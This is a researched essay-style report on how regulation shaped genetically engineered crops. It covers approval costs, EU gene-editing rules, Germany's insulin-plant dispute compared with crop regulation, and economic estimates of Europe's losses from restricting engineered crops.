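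AgroPages' *How long and how much* (2022) describes the survey's method. AgbioInvestor collected figures from BASF, Bayer, Corteva and Syngenta for traits in large commodity crops that were approved for cultivation in two countries and for import in at least five. Regulation accounted for 37.6 percent of the cost and 51.1 percent of the time. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) reports an earlier survey, also released by CropLife (CropLife Australia, 2011), which found a cost of $136 million and an average time of 13.1 years. Over the decade, the cost fell by $21 million and the time rose to 16.5 years.

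The industry wants lighter rules, and only its own members can check the figures. The survey also covers only products that multinationals took to a world market, so the $115 million figure does not apply to every engineered crop. Other estimates are lower. Experts in a survey that Beghin and colleagues use put approval of a gene-edited plant under GMO rules at $9 million, out of a total development cost of $20.5 million. The Canadian policy scholar Phillips reports that about 50 studies give an average of $7.8 million for one trait in one market, with a range from $53,000 to $14.8 million. If a company spends $43.2 million on seven markets, it spends about $6 million on each, so these figures conflict less than they seem to.

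The effect on product choice depends on how many hectares the costs are spread over. Beghin and colleagues calculated how much a gene-edited trait must be worth each year for its developer to recover its costs over 30 years, at a discount rate of 4 percent. Using the industry's figures, they got $31.1 million a year if regulators treat the plant as a GMO and $11.3 million if they treat it as conventional. Much of the gap arises because sales of a GMO start after 15 years instead of ten. In their model, half the growers eventually adopt the trait, and the yearly value is what the developer would earn if all of them did. Dividing that value by a crop's total area therefore gives the fee that each adopting farmer must pay per hectare.

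| Total area of the crop | Yearly fee per hectare under GMO rules | Yearly fee per hectare under conventional rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million hectares (about the size of American maize) | $0.78 | $0.28 |
| 400,000 hectares (about the size of American potatoes) | $78 | $28 |
| 40,000 hectares (a minor vegetable) | $777 | $282 |

The fee would barely matter to a maize farmer. A potato grower, whose crop sells for thousands of dollars per hectare, could afford $78 for a trait that saved several insecticide sprays, so approval costs alone do not explain the end of NewLeaf. The fee is a much bigger obstacle for the minor vegetable. Its growers often use many varieties, and a company might reach a tenth of them instead of half, which would push the fee above $3,800 under GMO rules. The developer could save money by applying for approval in fewer countries, but then growers could not safely export.

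The calculation has weak points. No company has taken the same plant through both systems, so Beghin and colleagues assumed the savings under conventional rules, for instance that breeding and field testing would take half as long. The USDA's trade service funded their work, and the United States has long pressed other countries to relax their rules. But the ratio between the two regimes was similar in all three of their cases, between 2.5 and 2.8, although the absolute costs differed greatly. One case, a French public institute's edited grapevine, would cost about $2.6 million to develop under conventional rules and $4.6 million under GMO rules, because it would need trials at eight sites instead of three and protection against activists who destroy trials.

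EU rules add a cost even for farmers who plant nothing in Europe. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, most of whom work for seed companies or their trade association, cite an industry estimate of €11 million to €16.7 million for permission to import an engineered crop as food or feed, and they put the wait at almost six years. According to research that Beghin and colleagues cite, the approval stage in the United States also lengthened, by 1,146 days after 1997, and came to exceed European delays. The narrow range of American products is therefore partly the result of American rules, not only European ones.

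Regulation is hardest on crops that only a few farmers need. Plum pox is a virus that ruins plum orchards in parts of Europe, and scientists have engineered a plum tree that resists it. The USDA cleared the tree in 2007, but the United States has since eradicated the disease, so American growers have little use for it. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the EU-funded work on such trees will reach the market, because universities and small firms cannot afford the approval. The countries that still have the disease also have rules that block the tree, and nobody sells it anywhere. Of all these products, the plum comes closest to being shut out by regulation, though breeders have also worked on resistance through conventional breeding.

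### Designing around the rules

Companies that cannot afford approval can sometimes design a plant that does not need it. In Europe they have usually done this through mutation breeding, which is exempt from GMO law. European farmers have been able to sow Clearfield oilseed rape, a mutation-bred crop that tolerates a weedkiller, since the early 2010s. It serves much the same purpose as the engineered rape that companies stopped testing in Europe after 1998. French farm and environmental groups sued over such varieties, but the resulting 2018 ruling restricted gene editing instead.

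The American company Cibus developed a weedkiller-tolerant canola with a gene-editing technique and won US approval for it in 2013. Lukasiewicz and Smulders note that the plant's recorded origin later changed to a spontaneous mutation that arose while the cells were growing in the laboratory. Under a technique-based law, the same plant is a GMO if its trait is attributed to gene editing, but its owner can argue that it is not if the trait is attributed to a spontaneous mutation.

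In the US, developers could avoid USDA regulation in a different way, by engineering crops without plant-pest material. The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro first engineered a creeping bentgrass for golf courses to tolerate glyphosate. Because the grass contained plant-pest DNA, Scotts had to petition the USDA to clear it, and did so in 2003. Pollen from a trial in Oregon spread for miles, and the USDA did not clear the grass until 2017. For a Kentucky bluegrass with the same trait, Scotts used only DNA from other plants and shot it into the cells on metal particles. In 2011 APHIS told Scotts that it had no authority over the bluegrass.

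The two grasses raised similar questions about weeds and pollen, but the review of one took 14 years while the other needed only a letter. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* explains that petitions were the only route until the USDA introduced its "Am I Regulated?" letters in 2011, and were so slow and expensive that large companies filed nearly all of them. The letters brought in smaller developers and less common plants. They also gave companies a reason to choose ingredients the law did not cover, whether or not those ingredients made the plant safer.

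### Europe's attempt to choose the traits

All the redirection so far was a by-product of rules with other aims. The EU's regulation on gene-edited plants, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2026, includes a deliberate attempt to redirect the technology. It will exempt NGT-1 plants, which breeders could also have produced conventionally, from GMO law. A plant qualifies as NGT-1 if, for example, each inserted or substituted stretch is no longer than 20 DNA letters and there are no more than 20 changes per set of chromosomes. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and will still need authorisation.

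Legislators excluded plants from NGT-1, however small the edit, if the developer intends them to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reports that the Parliament asked for this exclusion. These two traits dominate engineered crops in the Americas.

The legislators' reasons concern farming and have little to do with how the plants are bred. Farmers who misuse herbicide-tolerant crops can cause weeds to become resistant and end up spraying more, which would conflict with the EU's aim of cutting pesticide use. Insecticidal plants can also harm pollinators. The legislators acknowledge in the text that the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the regulation does not cover tolerant crops made by mutation breeding, so breeders can still use that method to supply European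 farmers with herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape. For that trait, the exclusion may again change which technique breeders use without removing the product.

The insecticide exclusion probably affects fewer plants. Bt crops are transgenic and stay under the old law anyway, so the exclusion applies only to plants that make an insecticide using genes from their own species or close relatives.

The regulation also offers developers of NGT-2 plants faster risk assessment and extra advice for traits such as higher yield, disease resistance, drought tolerance or better nutrition, with the stated aim to "steer the development" of these plants. Herbicide-tolerant plants don't qualify for these incentives, but insecticide-producing plants can. The Commission must monitor and report on the effects of the trait exclusion. These rules cannot have changed any product yet, because they apply only from July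 2028.

Countries with lighter rules and no such exclusion give some idea of what breeders would have done anyway. Lukasiewicz and Smulders list 23 gene-edited crop products that companies have sold, won approval for or scheduled for launch. Only two tolerate herbicides, one of them the Cibus canola, and none makes an insecticide. The rest include a tomato with more GABA, which its Japanese seller promotes as healthy, a lettuce that browns slowly, disease-resistant wheat and seedless blackberries. These traits are far more varied than those of transgenic crops, where four fifths of events have one of the two dominant traits. Cheaper approval is a plausible reason, and it would fit the plum and the minor vegetable. Another is that editing is good at switching off a plant's own genes, which is more useful for slowing browning than for killing caterpillars. *Worldwide study on field trials of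 biotechnological crops* likewise finds that yield and stress resistance were the most common subjects in 33 articles on trials of edited plants from 2018 to 2023.

Few of these products have sold well. The GABA tomato and the lettuce are sold mainly as seed to home gardeners. Calyxt's soybean oil, on sale from 2019, is no longer available, and the American company Pairwise withdrew its milder mustard greens within a year because it had no foothold in the salad market. According to a report for the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, edited strawberries announced for 2024 were still not on sale in North America in 2025. Lighter regulation got more kinds of plant approved, but developers still had to find farmers, processors and shops that wanted them, and small companies were bad at that.

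Small companies made most of the early edited plants. Lukasiewicz and Smulders expect more herbicide-tolerant plants as the large seed companies start editing too, because farmers want that trait. Inari, an American company, plans a herbicide-tolerant edited soybean for Canada in 2027 at the earliest. The company would need a full authorisation to sell it in the EU, even if only as animal feed, while an edited soybean with a higher yield and an equally small change to its DNA could qualify as NGT-1.

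## Medicine and farming compared: one technique under two sets of rules

European doctors prescribe insulin from engineered bacteria, and European cheese makers use enzymes from engineered microbes, yet farmers in the same countries plant almost no engineered seed. This suggests that weaker biotechnology alone does not explain why Europe fell behind the United States in engineered crops, although the two differ in much besides their crop rules.

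### A test for general purpose technologies

The comparison assumes that drug makers and seed companies share one technology, so that progress in one industry can help the other. *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) introduced the term "general purpose technology" and set three requirements: wide use, continued improvement and "innovational complementarities", meaning that improvements in the technology make research more productive in the industries that use it. In the paper's model, each industry that adopts the technology also gives the technology's suppliers another reason to improve it. A ban on engineered crops could therefore slow progress in medicine a little, by removing some of the customers for better methods.

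Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, used patents to test whether genetic engineering has the features of a general purpose technology. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer spliced foreign DNA into a bacterium, which then copied it, and hundreds of companies later licensed their patents. Feldman and Yoon compared these patents with a control group of similar origin on how far they complemented other technologies, how widely people could apply them, and how sharply they broke with earlier work. They conclude only that patent data may reveal the characteristics of a general purpose technology.

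Feldman and Yoon's result supports treating genetic engineering as a general purpose technology. But they chose patents that already looked like a strong candidate, so the result does not show that their method could identify such a technology in advance. Patents are also a poor measure of how much an invention raised output.

### Hoechst's insulin plant

For about sixty years drug companies extracted nearly all insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1982 the FDA approved Humulin, a human insulin that the American company Eli Lilly made with engineered bacteria. It was the first drug of its kind, according to Suzanne White Junod, the agency's historian. The review took five months, compared with an average of 31.5 months, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Happy 43rd birthday, GMO insulin* (2025).

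Hoechst, a chemical company that had made insulin in Frankfurt since 1923, planned to switch to making it with bacteria too. In 1984 a national safety commission discussed the planned factory in confidence and gave it a safety rating. In June 1985 the regional authority approved construction under the ordinary law on factory emissions. Officials treated the process like the fermentation of wine or cheese, so they did not have to hold a public hearing (Arthur Daemmrich, in Silvia's collection *Reversal of Fortune?*, 1999).

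Local residents who feared air and water pollution formed a group whose name means "Höchst Snoops and Main River Watchdogs", and the Green party supported them. According to a Bundestag paper, licensing officials lacked expertise and relied on a safety commission whose powers in such cases were undefined. The authority approved the second stage, in which Hoechst would extract a precursor of insulin from the bacteria, but reversed itself after several hundred citizens objected. *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*, in The Scientist, reported that officials wanted more time to study a 20-page document from an environmental group. In 1988 a change in the emissions law required factories to keep all micro-organisms out of their waste water, which helped to block Hoechst's plant and two others where BASF and Behringwerke planned to make engineered drugs.

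In November 1989 a court in the state of Hesse ordered Hoechst to stop building a factory that would make insulin with gene technology. The judges ruled that until parliament specifically allowed the technology, "plants using genetic technology may not be constructed and operated", according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. The court treated the lack of a law as a prohibition, whereas in the United States the lack of a law covering Scotts' engineered bluegrass left the company free to sell it. Hoechst had already spent about $35 million. Meanwhile, Eli Lilly sold its American-made insulin to German patients.

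Within a year, parliament passed the missing law, the Genetic Engineering Act (*GenTG*), which took effect on 1 July 1990. It made such factories legal in principle but greatly increased the paperwork for laboratories. Even the safest experiments, such as work with harmless strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, required nearly a hundred forms, according to Daemmrich. Scientific organisations, including the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, campaigned for a revision in the name of academic freedom (von Schwerin, Klassen and Brandt, *Gentechnik und die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, 2023). Companies warned that scientists were leaving for America, and unemployment was high after German reunification. The revised *Genetic Engineering Act* of 16 December 1993 kept the system of safety levels but dropped formal approval for the safest work.

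In June 1994 the authorities approved a $66.8 million insulin plant for Hoechst after a wait of more than two years, according to The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994). They licensed one part of the plant under the new gene law and the rest under the emissions law. Regular production reportedly began only in 1998. If so, gene-technology permits cannot explain the last four of the fourteen years. Hoechst also needed approval for the insulin itself. The European Medicines Agency handled an application for a later version through a single procedure for the whole EU.

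The next insulin plant on the site went much faster. Hoechst's successor Aventis got permission in December 2000, broke ground in April 2001 and had the plant ready by February 2002, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. CHEManager's *Sanofi investiert in hochmoderne Insulinproduktionsanlage in Frankfurt* (2024) reports that Sanofi, the present owner, is investing about €1.3 billion in another plant and that some 4,000 people at the site work directly or indirectly on insulin. The dispute delayed German production by years but did not drive it away permanently.

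Some investment was displaced. After two years of debate, the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy moved a planned $150 million factory from Basel to nearby France. Hoechst had agreed in 1981 to pay $70 million over ten years for a new molecular biology department at Massachusetts General Hospital, but that was three years before the safety rating for its insulin plant. The company wanted to train its scientists in methods that Americans knew best.

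Silvia writes in the foreword, without giving a source, that thousands of biotechnology entrepreneurs left Germany. Daemmrich reasons that if the rules had driven companies out, German investment in American chemicals, a category that includes drugs, should have risen in the 1980s. It stayed at about $2 billion a year and grew mainly after 1992, when Germany was relaxing its rules. But the figures cover the entire chemical industry, so a few relocated laboratories would hardly show up in them.

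### Why German biotechnology grew

Germany had barely a handful of biotechnology start-ups at the beginning of the 1990s and several hundred by 1999, according to Casper's *National Institutional Frameworks and High-Technology Innovation in Germany* (1999). The 1993 revision may help explain this growth. Horst Domdey, a biochemist who left the University of Munich to found companies, writes in Silvia's collection that permits took less than a month after the revision, and in one case three days.

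But start-ups surged from about 1997, more than three years after parliament changed the law. In the meantime, the federal government had held a competition called BioRegio, in which 17 regions submitted plans for building up a biotechnology industry. Public money matched private investment up to half of the total. A start-up that raised one million marks from investors could borrow two million more from public development banks and did not have to repay the loan if the company failed. *The Birth of German Biotechnology Industry* (2004) finds that venture capital was crucial for high-risk projects. Venture capital investment in Germany grew by nearly 500 percent after 1996, and by 2000 the country had almost as many biotechnology firms as Britain, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung.

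Casper traces Germany's earlier weakness to its economic institutions. Scientists tended to stay with one employer, and courts enforced contracts that stopped rivals from hiring them away. Investors had no stock exchange where they could easily sell shares in a young company. These conditions would have held back start-ups under any gene law. Revising the law was probably necessary, since few investors would back a laboratory that could not get permits, but the timing suggests that money set off the boom.

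### How far Europe trailed in medicine

Europe was well behind even after the boom began. The following figures come from another chapter of Silvia's collection, by Maryann Feldman, Cynthia Ronzio and Oliver Pfirrmann. The ecu was the EU's unit of account before the euro.

| Measure | United States | Europe | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised biotechnology firms, mostly around 1997 | 1,384 | 716 | 173 |
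| Firms with at least 1 million ecu of venture finance, mid-1990s | 98 | 33 | 4 |
| Biotechnology patent applications by residents, 1992 | 1,358 | – | 479 |
| Biotechnology patent applications by residents, 1997 | 3,014 | – | 649 |

Researchers used different definitions to count the firms, so the ratios are approximate. Most of these firms worked on medicine, although some served other industries.

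Europe trailed much less in using the drugs than in inventing them. By 2008 the FDA had approved 130 protein drugs, 95 of them made by genetic engineering, according to *Early Recombinant Protein Therapeutics* (2017). European patients could get most of these drugs too.

Europe's lag in medicine gives a rough idea of how far it would have trailed in crops without the moratorium. The United States had about twice as many biotechnology firms as Europe and three times as many with substantial venture finance, although no European government had halted approvals of engineered drugs. In crops, the United States had about six times as many field trials by 2001, and today it has more than a thousand times the planted area. These gaps measure different things, so one cannot be subtracted from another. A general European weakness in biotechnology might explain a gap of two or three to one, but it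 cannot plausibly explain the gap in planting.

### What the public accepted

Lights reports in *Not Invented Here #5*, an article for a British free-market institute, that support for medical biotechnology ranges from 57 to 91 percent in the US and the EU, and that support for food uses averages 30 points lower. The EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey found a similar divide. About two thirds of respondents approved of gene therapy, many only under strict laws, while opponents of engineered food outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

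Switzerland, which is outside the EU, voted on both uses. In 1998 voters rejected a proposal to ban engineered animals, the release of engineered organisms and patents on them, after a campaign in which drug companies and scientists warned about the effect on medical research. In 2005 voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing engineered crops, which parliament has since extended several times. The 1998 proposal also covered crops, so the Swiss seem to have been willing to restrict farming once they could do so without restricting medicine.

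Medicine did not always have this advantage. Von Schwerin and colleagues describe how the birth of the first test-tube baby in Britain in 1978 and the start of embryo research led Germans to link genetic engineering with human breeding. In the 1980s the public also learned how many doctors and scientists had taken part in Nazi eugenics. The people who stopped Hoechst's factory were objecting to a medicine that diabetics need to stay alive. By 1998, Domdey reports, 70 percent of Germans approved of medical uses, though he promoted the industry and had reason to choose a favourable poll.

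### Benefit, containment, market size and law

Lights attributes the divide to campaigners attacking food and largely leaving medicine alone. But this does not explain why the campaigns against food succeeded, or why the one against German insulin eventually failed. Medicine differs from farming in who benefits, where the engineered organism lives and how much a customer will pay. In some products, the first two differences do not occur together.

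| | Organisms in a closed factory | Organisms in open fields |
|---|---|---|
| Medical use | Insulin: accepted after a dispute in Germany | Drug-making plants: very few EU trials |
| Food use | Cheese-making enzymes: widely used | Engineered maize: resisted in most countries |

In this table, containment predicts acceptance better than medical benefit does. Many cheese makers now curdle milk with an enzyme from engineered microbes instead of the same enzyme from calves' stomachs, the traditional source. Plants engineered to make medicines seldom reached a field trial in Europe. Neither example is conclusive. EU law does not require a label on the cheese, so most shoppers never had to decide whether to accept it. The medicine-making plants also had little commercial success in the United States, despite far more trials there.

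Golden Rice has a benefit as visible as that of many medicines, but this did not make the crop acceptable. Scientists developed it more than twenty years ago to prevent blindness in children by adding beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Opponents destroyed a trial in the Philippines in 2013. Lights attributes the crop's slow progress to activists, but the first version also contained too little beta carotene to help much. However, the rice would benefit poor families in Asia, while much of the campaign against it came from organisations with supporters in rich countries.

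Containment is easier for drugs partly because patients need such small amounts that one closed building can supply millions of people, which would be impossible for maize. The Aventis plant in Frankfurt makes about 1,700 kilograms of long-acting insulin a year, enough for around three million people at a typical dose of 40 units, or about 1.5 milligrams, a day.

A drug company can also recover the cost of approval from a small market, because insurers and health services pay high prices for a drug that a few thousand patients need. A seed company can seldom do this with a minor crop.

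The remaining difference is the law. The EU regulates both medicines and crops by technique, so this was not the main obstacle for crops. Since 1995 companies have had to submit drugs made with engineered DNA to the centralised procedure, in which one scientific committee assesses a drug and the Commission approves it for all member states. Governments can object but seldom do. The requirement became an advantage for companies because one application opened the whole European market. Crop applications also go to a central scientific body, but governments then repeatedly deadlock over them.

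The EU quickly set aside some of its rules on engineered organisms during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some vaccines consisted of live engineered viruses, so companies testing them needed permission under the laws on engineered organisms as well as those on medicines. In July 2020, less than a month after the Commission proposed it, the EU suspended the first of these requirements for trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. Germany relaxed its gene law within four years of passing it. In both cases people could see the harm linked to the rules, whether it was deaths, lost jobs or German pharmacies selling an American company's insulin. Refusing engineered maize mostly hurt farmers, and much of the public never noticed. This fits the competition-dependent thesis, though public sympathy for patients would produce the same pattern.

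### Gene editing returns to farming

The next tools for farming came from outside crop breeding. In 2007 scientists at Danisco, a Danish food ingredients company, showed that yogurt bacteria use CRISPR to resist viruses. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed how to turn this system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. Charpentier did part of the work in Sweden. By August 2013 teams in China, Britain and the United States had reported using the tool in plants. The American team was based partly in the Massachusetts General Hospital department that Hoechst had paid to set up.

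Europe's rules therefore held back the genetic engineering of crops while the underlying methods kept improving in other fields, including in European laboratories. But nobody knows whether the tools would have come sooner or taken a different form if crop companies had been a larger market for them. CRISPR also came mainly from basic research on bacteria, which would probably have gone ahead whatever happened to drugs or crops.

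When the technique returned to farming, people again disagreed about how to classify it. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* describes how some saw edited crops as a continuation of traditional breeding, while others saw a new biotechnology and asked whose interests it served. In medicine the distinction mattered much less. In February 2024 the Commission approved the first CRISPR medicine, a treatment for two inherited blood diseases, while an edited crop still needed the same authorisation as a transgenic one.

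## Economic estimates: what Europe gave up

Dafoe argues that competition pushes reluctant societies to adopt useful technologies. If he is right, a society can hold out for long only if doing so costs little. Europe has refused to grow most engineered crops for almost thirty years. Dafoe's theory can explain this refusal if it cost Europe little, but a large cost would be evidence against the theory, because Europe would have resisted strong pressure.

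Economists can't observe a Europe that adopted engineered crops, so they estimate what it gave up using data from farms in other countries, national yield statistics and simulations. Their results range from no yield gain to gains that would greatly improve a farm's finances.

### What adopting farmers gained

The most widely quoted figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which pooled 147 studies comparing engineered and conventional soybeans, maize or cotton on farms or in field trials. The table gives the average percentage difference, with an asterisk where it could be due to chance.

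| Outcome | All crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22 | +25 | +9 |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37 | −42 | +2* |
| Cost of pesticide | −39 | −43 | −25 |
| Total production cost | +3* | +5 | −7* |
| Farmer's profit | +68 | +69 | +64* |

Profit here means revenue minus variable costs such as seed and sprays. It does not subtract the cost of land, buildings and machinery, so a 68 percent rise in profit does not mean that a farm's income rose by two thirds.

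These averages are a poor guide to Europe because they include many farms in poor countries, where gains were larger. After adjusting for other differences, Klümper and Qaim found that yield gains were 14 percentage points higher in developing countries than in rich ones, and profit gains 60 points higher. Their yield regression implies that insect-resistant crops in rich countries yielded about 6 percent more in studies published outside journals and about 18 percent more in journal articles. Klümper and Qaim suspect that reports from campaign groups lower the first figure, but journals may also be more likely to publish large effects. Many of the original studies did not report their sample sizes or variances, so Klümper and Qaim could not give more weight to the more precise ones.

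Graham Brookes, a British consultant, estimates in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (2026) that engineered crops raised farmers' incomes by $384.9 billion over 29 years, or $106 per hectare. In 2024 the gain was $29 billion, equal to 6.4 percent of the value of the world's soybeans, maize, cotton and canola. Brookes takes yield and cost effects from published studies, fills the gaps with estimates and multiplies by the area planted, so the total has the weaknesses of those studies.

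Brookes's data include one European country, Romania, that lost a crop its farmers had already adopted. Romanian farmers began growing herbicide-tolerant soybeans in 1999, and by 2006 these covered 80 percent of the country's soybean area. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007 (Noack, Engist and colleagues, 2024, *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*). By Brookes's figures, the seed had been worth about $45 per hectare a year to farmers. Romania joined anyway because a few million dollars in soybean income was trivial compared with the benefits of EU membership.

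### What national yields show

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, found that American yields of maize, cotton and soybeans rose strongly from 1980 to 2011, but no faster after engineered seed arrived in 1996 than before. If engineered seed had raised yields by 20 percent, the gain should appear in these national statistics. One group of researchers argued that annual growth in maize yields had increased from 0.10 to 0.13 tonnes per hectare, but did not report whether the change was statistically significant.

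Heinemann, a geneticist in New Zealand, led a team that compared maize yields in the United States and Western Europe between 1986 and 2011. According to GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to engineered crops, the team found that yields were slightly lower in the United States. This is good evidence that Europe did not fall far behind without the technology. It is weaker evidence on whether the technology works, because the period includes ten years before anyone sold engineered maize, and the two regions differ in climate and irrigation. European farmers also kept buying conventional seed from the companies that supplied America, so they benefited from much of the same breeding.

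Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, made the most careful comparison across countries, using data on 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019. They first measured how yields changed after a country allowed an engineered crop. They then subtracted the change in that country for crops with no engineered seed on the market, such as wheat, to remove the effect of good weather or better farming there. Finally, they subtracted the same comparison for countries that kept their bans, to remove the effect of worldwide progress in a particular crop.

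On average, yields of the approved crops rose by about 40 percent over ten years. But the effect depended heavily on income and climate, because poor farmers have fewer ways to control pests, and frost kills many insects. In a country like India, engineered maize would raise national yields by 64 percent. In a country like the United States, only cotton yields rose by a statistically significant amount.

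Hansen and Wingender estimate that engineered varieties raised maize yields in rich, cool countries by about 7 percent over ten years. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 8 percent to a gain of about 25 percent, so an effect of zero is possible but not established. Much of Europe is similar to the United States in income and frost, which makes a modest gain in maize yields more plausible than no gain or a gain of 22 percent.

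### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing actual yield with potential yield, which is what a plant could produce with enough water and nutrients and no pests. Herbicide tolerance and Bt do not raise potential yield. They reduce losses to weeds and insects, so the gain depends on how large those losses were. One review that the National Academies cite found that Bt protection against the corn borer saved 7 to 12 percent of the harvest on the estimated 12 to 25 percent of American maize land where the insect was common. Across the country, all Bt maize brought yields only 3 to 4 percent closer to their potential. A gain that small, spread over more than a decade, would be hard to see in national yields because drought can change them by much more in one year, so the farm studies and the flat national trend are less contradictory than they look.

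Farmers also choose whether to adopt engineered seed, and early adopters tend to be better at farming or better off. In Pakistan, growers of Bt cotton had more education, more land and better access to credit than other cotton growers. Comparing the two groups therefore attributes some of the effect of these advantages to the seed. Seed companies may put their best conventional breeding into the varieties that carry their engineered traits. In one Illinois experiment, Bt maize yielded 7 percent more than its non-Bt counterpart in one pair of varieties and 18 percent more in another, although there was little insect damage for the trait to prevent.

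Researchers avoided the problem of selection by choosing at random which farmers in Bangladesh got Bt aubergine seed. Farmers who got it had 50 percent higher yields and 40 percent lower pesticide costs, according to Noack and colleagues. Selection therefore cannot explain all the gains in poor countries, but nobody has run a similar trial with European maize growers.

Some errors make the estimated benefits too small. When many farmers plant Bt maize, their neighbours also have fewer corn borers. By 2009 the insect had become scarce in much of the American Midwest. A study that compares fields with and without Bt maize then finds little difference, even though the technology has helped both.

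The value of a trait also depends on what a farmer would use instead. Australian cotton growers already controlled bollworms by spraying heavily, so Bt cotton did not raise their yields, but it cut their costs by letting them spray less. Farmers in rich countries generally have more insecticides, weedkillers and advisers than farmers in poor ones, so they have less to gain. Stalk borers are harder to reach with sprays, so maize growers in the Ebro valley had a better reason to buy Bt seed than growers in most of Europe.

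The National Academies' review found that herbicide-tolerant crops gave American farmers more flexibility and saved them time, which some families used to earn money away from the farm, according to an article in Choices, an American magazine on agricultural economics. These benefits explain why Americans adopted the crops better than yield does. Most studies of farm profit leave them out, so they underestimate what European farmers might have gained.

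Economists also disagree about how much engineered crops have lowered prices. If the crops raise world supply, prices fall, and farmers in countries with bans may spend less on fertiliser and get lower yields. Noack and colleagues point out that comparing countries would then overstate the gain from the seed, because part of the gap would come from that drop in yields. They cite an estimate that the crops had lowered prices by 10 to 20 percent. Barbosa, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies*, get a far smaller effect from a model of world farming and trade. In their preliminary results, crop prices fall by 1.3 percent worldwide and 0.4 percent in the United States. Their model leaves out animal feed, the main use of maize and soybean meal, so its price effects for those crops are particularly uncertain.

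### Pesticides and wildlife

Europe's refusal also had environmental effects, which most income estimates leave out. Bt crops have clearly reduced insecticide spraying, and one study of Indian cotton estimates that they prevent millions of poisonings a year among small farmers. Herbicide-tolerant crops have a worse record, because they led farmers to use far more glyphosate and weeds became resistant. In the United States, the overall toxicity of pesticides fell at first and later rose, partly because of resistance. In Brazil, researchers linked glyphosate in rivers downstream of soybean farms to more premature births and higher infant mortality.

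The effects on wildlife are also mixed. Noack and colleagues report that engineered crops increased bird diversity in the United States overall. Insect-eating birds benefited, especially around Bt cotton, while plant-eating birds declined, most around engineered soybeans. Researchers have no comparable long-term data for bees, butterflies or soil life.

European farmers therefore gave up some reduction in insecticides and avoided a probable increase in glyphosate. That reduction might have been modest, because cotton, the crop with the largest reductions, covers little European land, and stalk borers are hard to reach with sprays. Europe would quite possibly have gained from Bt maize and lost from herbicide-tolerant crops, but its approval system blocked almost all engineered crops.

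### What European adoption would do to emissions

In the best-known simulation of European adoption, Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that growing engineered crops could cut the EU's greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 7.5 percent of its agricultural emissions in 2017. Maize accounts for 21 million tonnes of that cut and oilseed rape for 9 million.

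The argument runs from yields to land. If European farmers harvest more from the same fields, farmers elsewhere need less land, and less forest turns into cropland. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Environmental Case for Genetically Engineered Crops*, from the think tank that published the analysis with Qaim, explains the assumptions:

- Insect resistance raises yields by 9.7 percent and herbicide tolerance by 6.5 percent, the averages for rich countries in a meta-analysis.
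- European farmers use the traits on maize, soybeans, cotton, oilseed rape and sugar beet as widely as American farmers did in 2017.
- Every extra tonne grown in Europe replaces one tonne grown elsewhere.

The third assumption matters most because, according to Seed World, more than 84 percent of the saving comes from the carbon that land could store if nobody farmed it. If an extra European tonne replaced only half a tonne elsewhere, the saving would fall by roughly half. The Breakthrough Institute concedes that one-for-one replacement probably overstates the benefit. It argues that other countries would follow Europe's example and more than make up the difference, but nobody has tested this.

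The yield assumptions are generous too. If the two gains are additive, maize with both traits yields about 16 percent more, over twice Hansen and Wingender's estimate for a country like the United States. Qaim also co-wrote the 2014 meta-analysis and the review by Noack and colleagues, so the three assessments are not independent.

Brookes (2022), in *Genetically Modified (GM) Crop Use 1996–2020*, put the saving from all engineered crops worldwide in 2020 at 23.6 million tonnes, counting lower fuel use and the carbon that soil holds when farmers plough less. The simulation's estimate for Europe alone is larger because it includes land use.

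Huang and You (2024), in *The Unexpected Impact of Genetically Modified Crops on Global Carbon Emissions*, found the opposite. In their comparison of 145 countries from 1985 to 2018, adopting the crops raised a country's agricultural emissions by about 7 percent. Farmers who earned more from each hectare moved onto poorer land and used 23 percent more fertiliser per hectare.

Huang and You mainly measure emissions inside each country, while Kovak and colleagues count land spared elsewhere. Huang and You also found that emissions per unit of crop rose more in poorer countries, so their average may not apply to Europe, where there is less reason to plough up new land. Their result still shows that higher yields do not necessarily spare land, as the simulation assumes they do.

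The argument about determinism depends little on which estimate is closer, because most of the saving would come from forests and grassland outside Europe. Losing that saving cost no European farmer, company or finance ministry any money, so it put no competitive pressure on Europe to change its rules.

### A rough calculation of Europe's loss

Brookes's income figures allow an estimate of what European farmers gave up in a year. In the low case, the only engineered crop they plant is insect-resistant maize, on a quarter of the maize area, about the share that Bt maize had in America around 2000. Their gain is set at $40 per hectare, roughly half of Brookes's worldwide average for such maize, to allow for selection and for Europe's wide choice of sprays. The EU has about 15.1 million hectares of maize, the area used in *Correction*, a notice amending a study on cover crops. The total gain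 is about $150 million, or €140 million.

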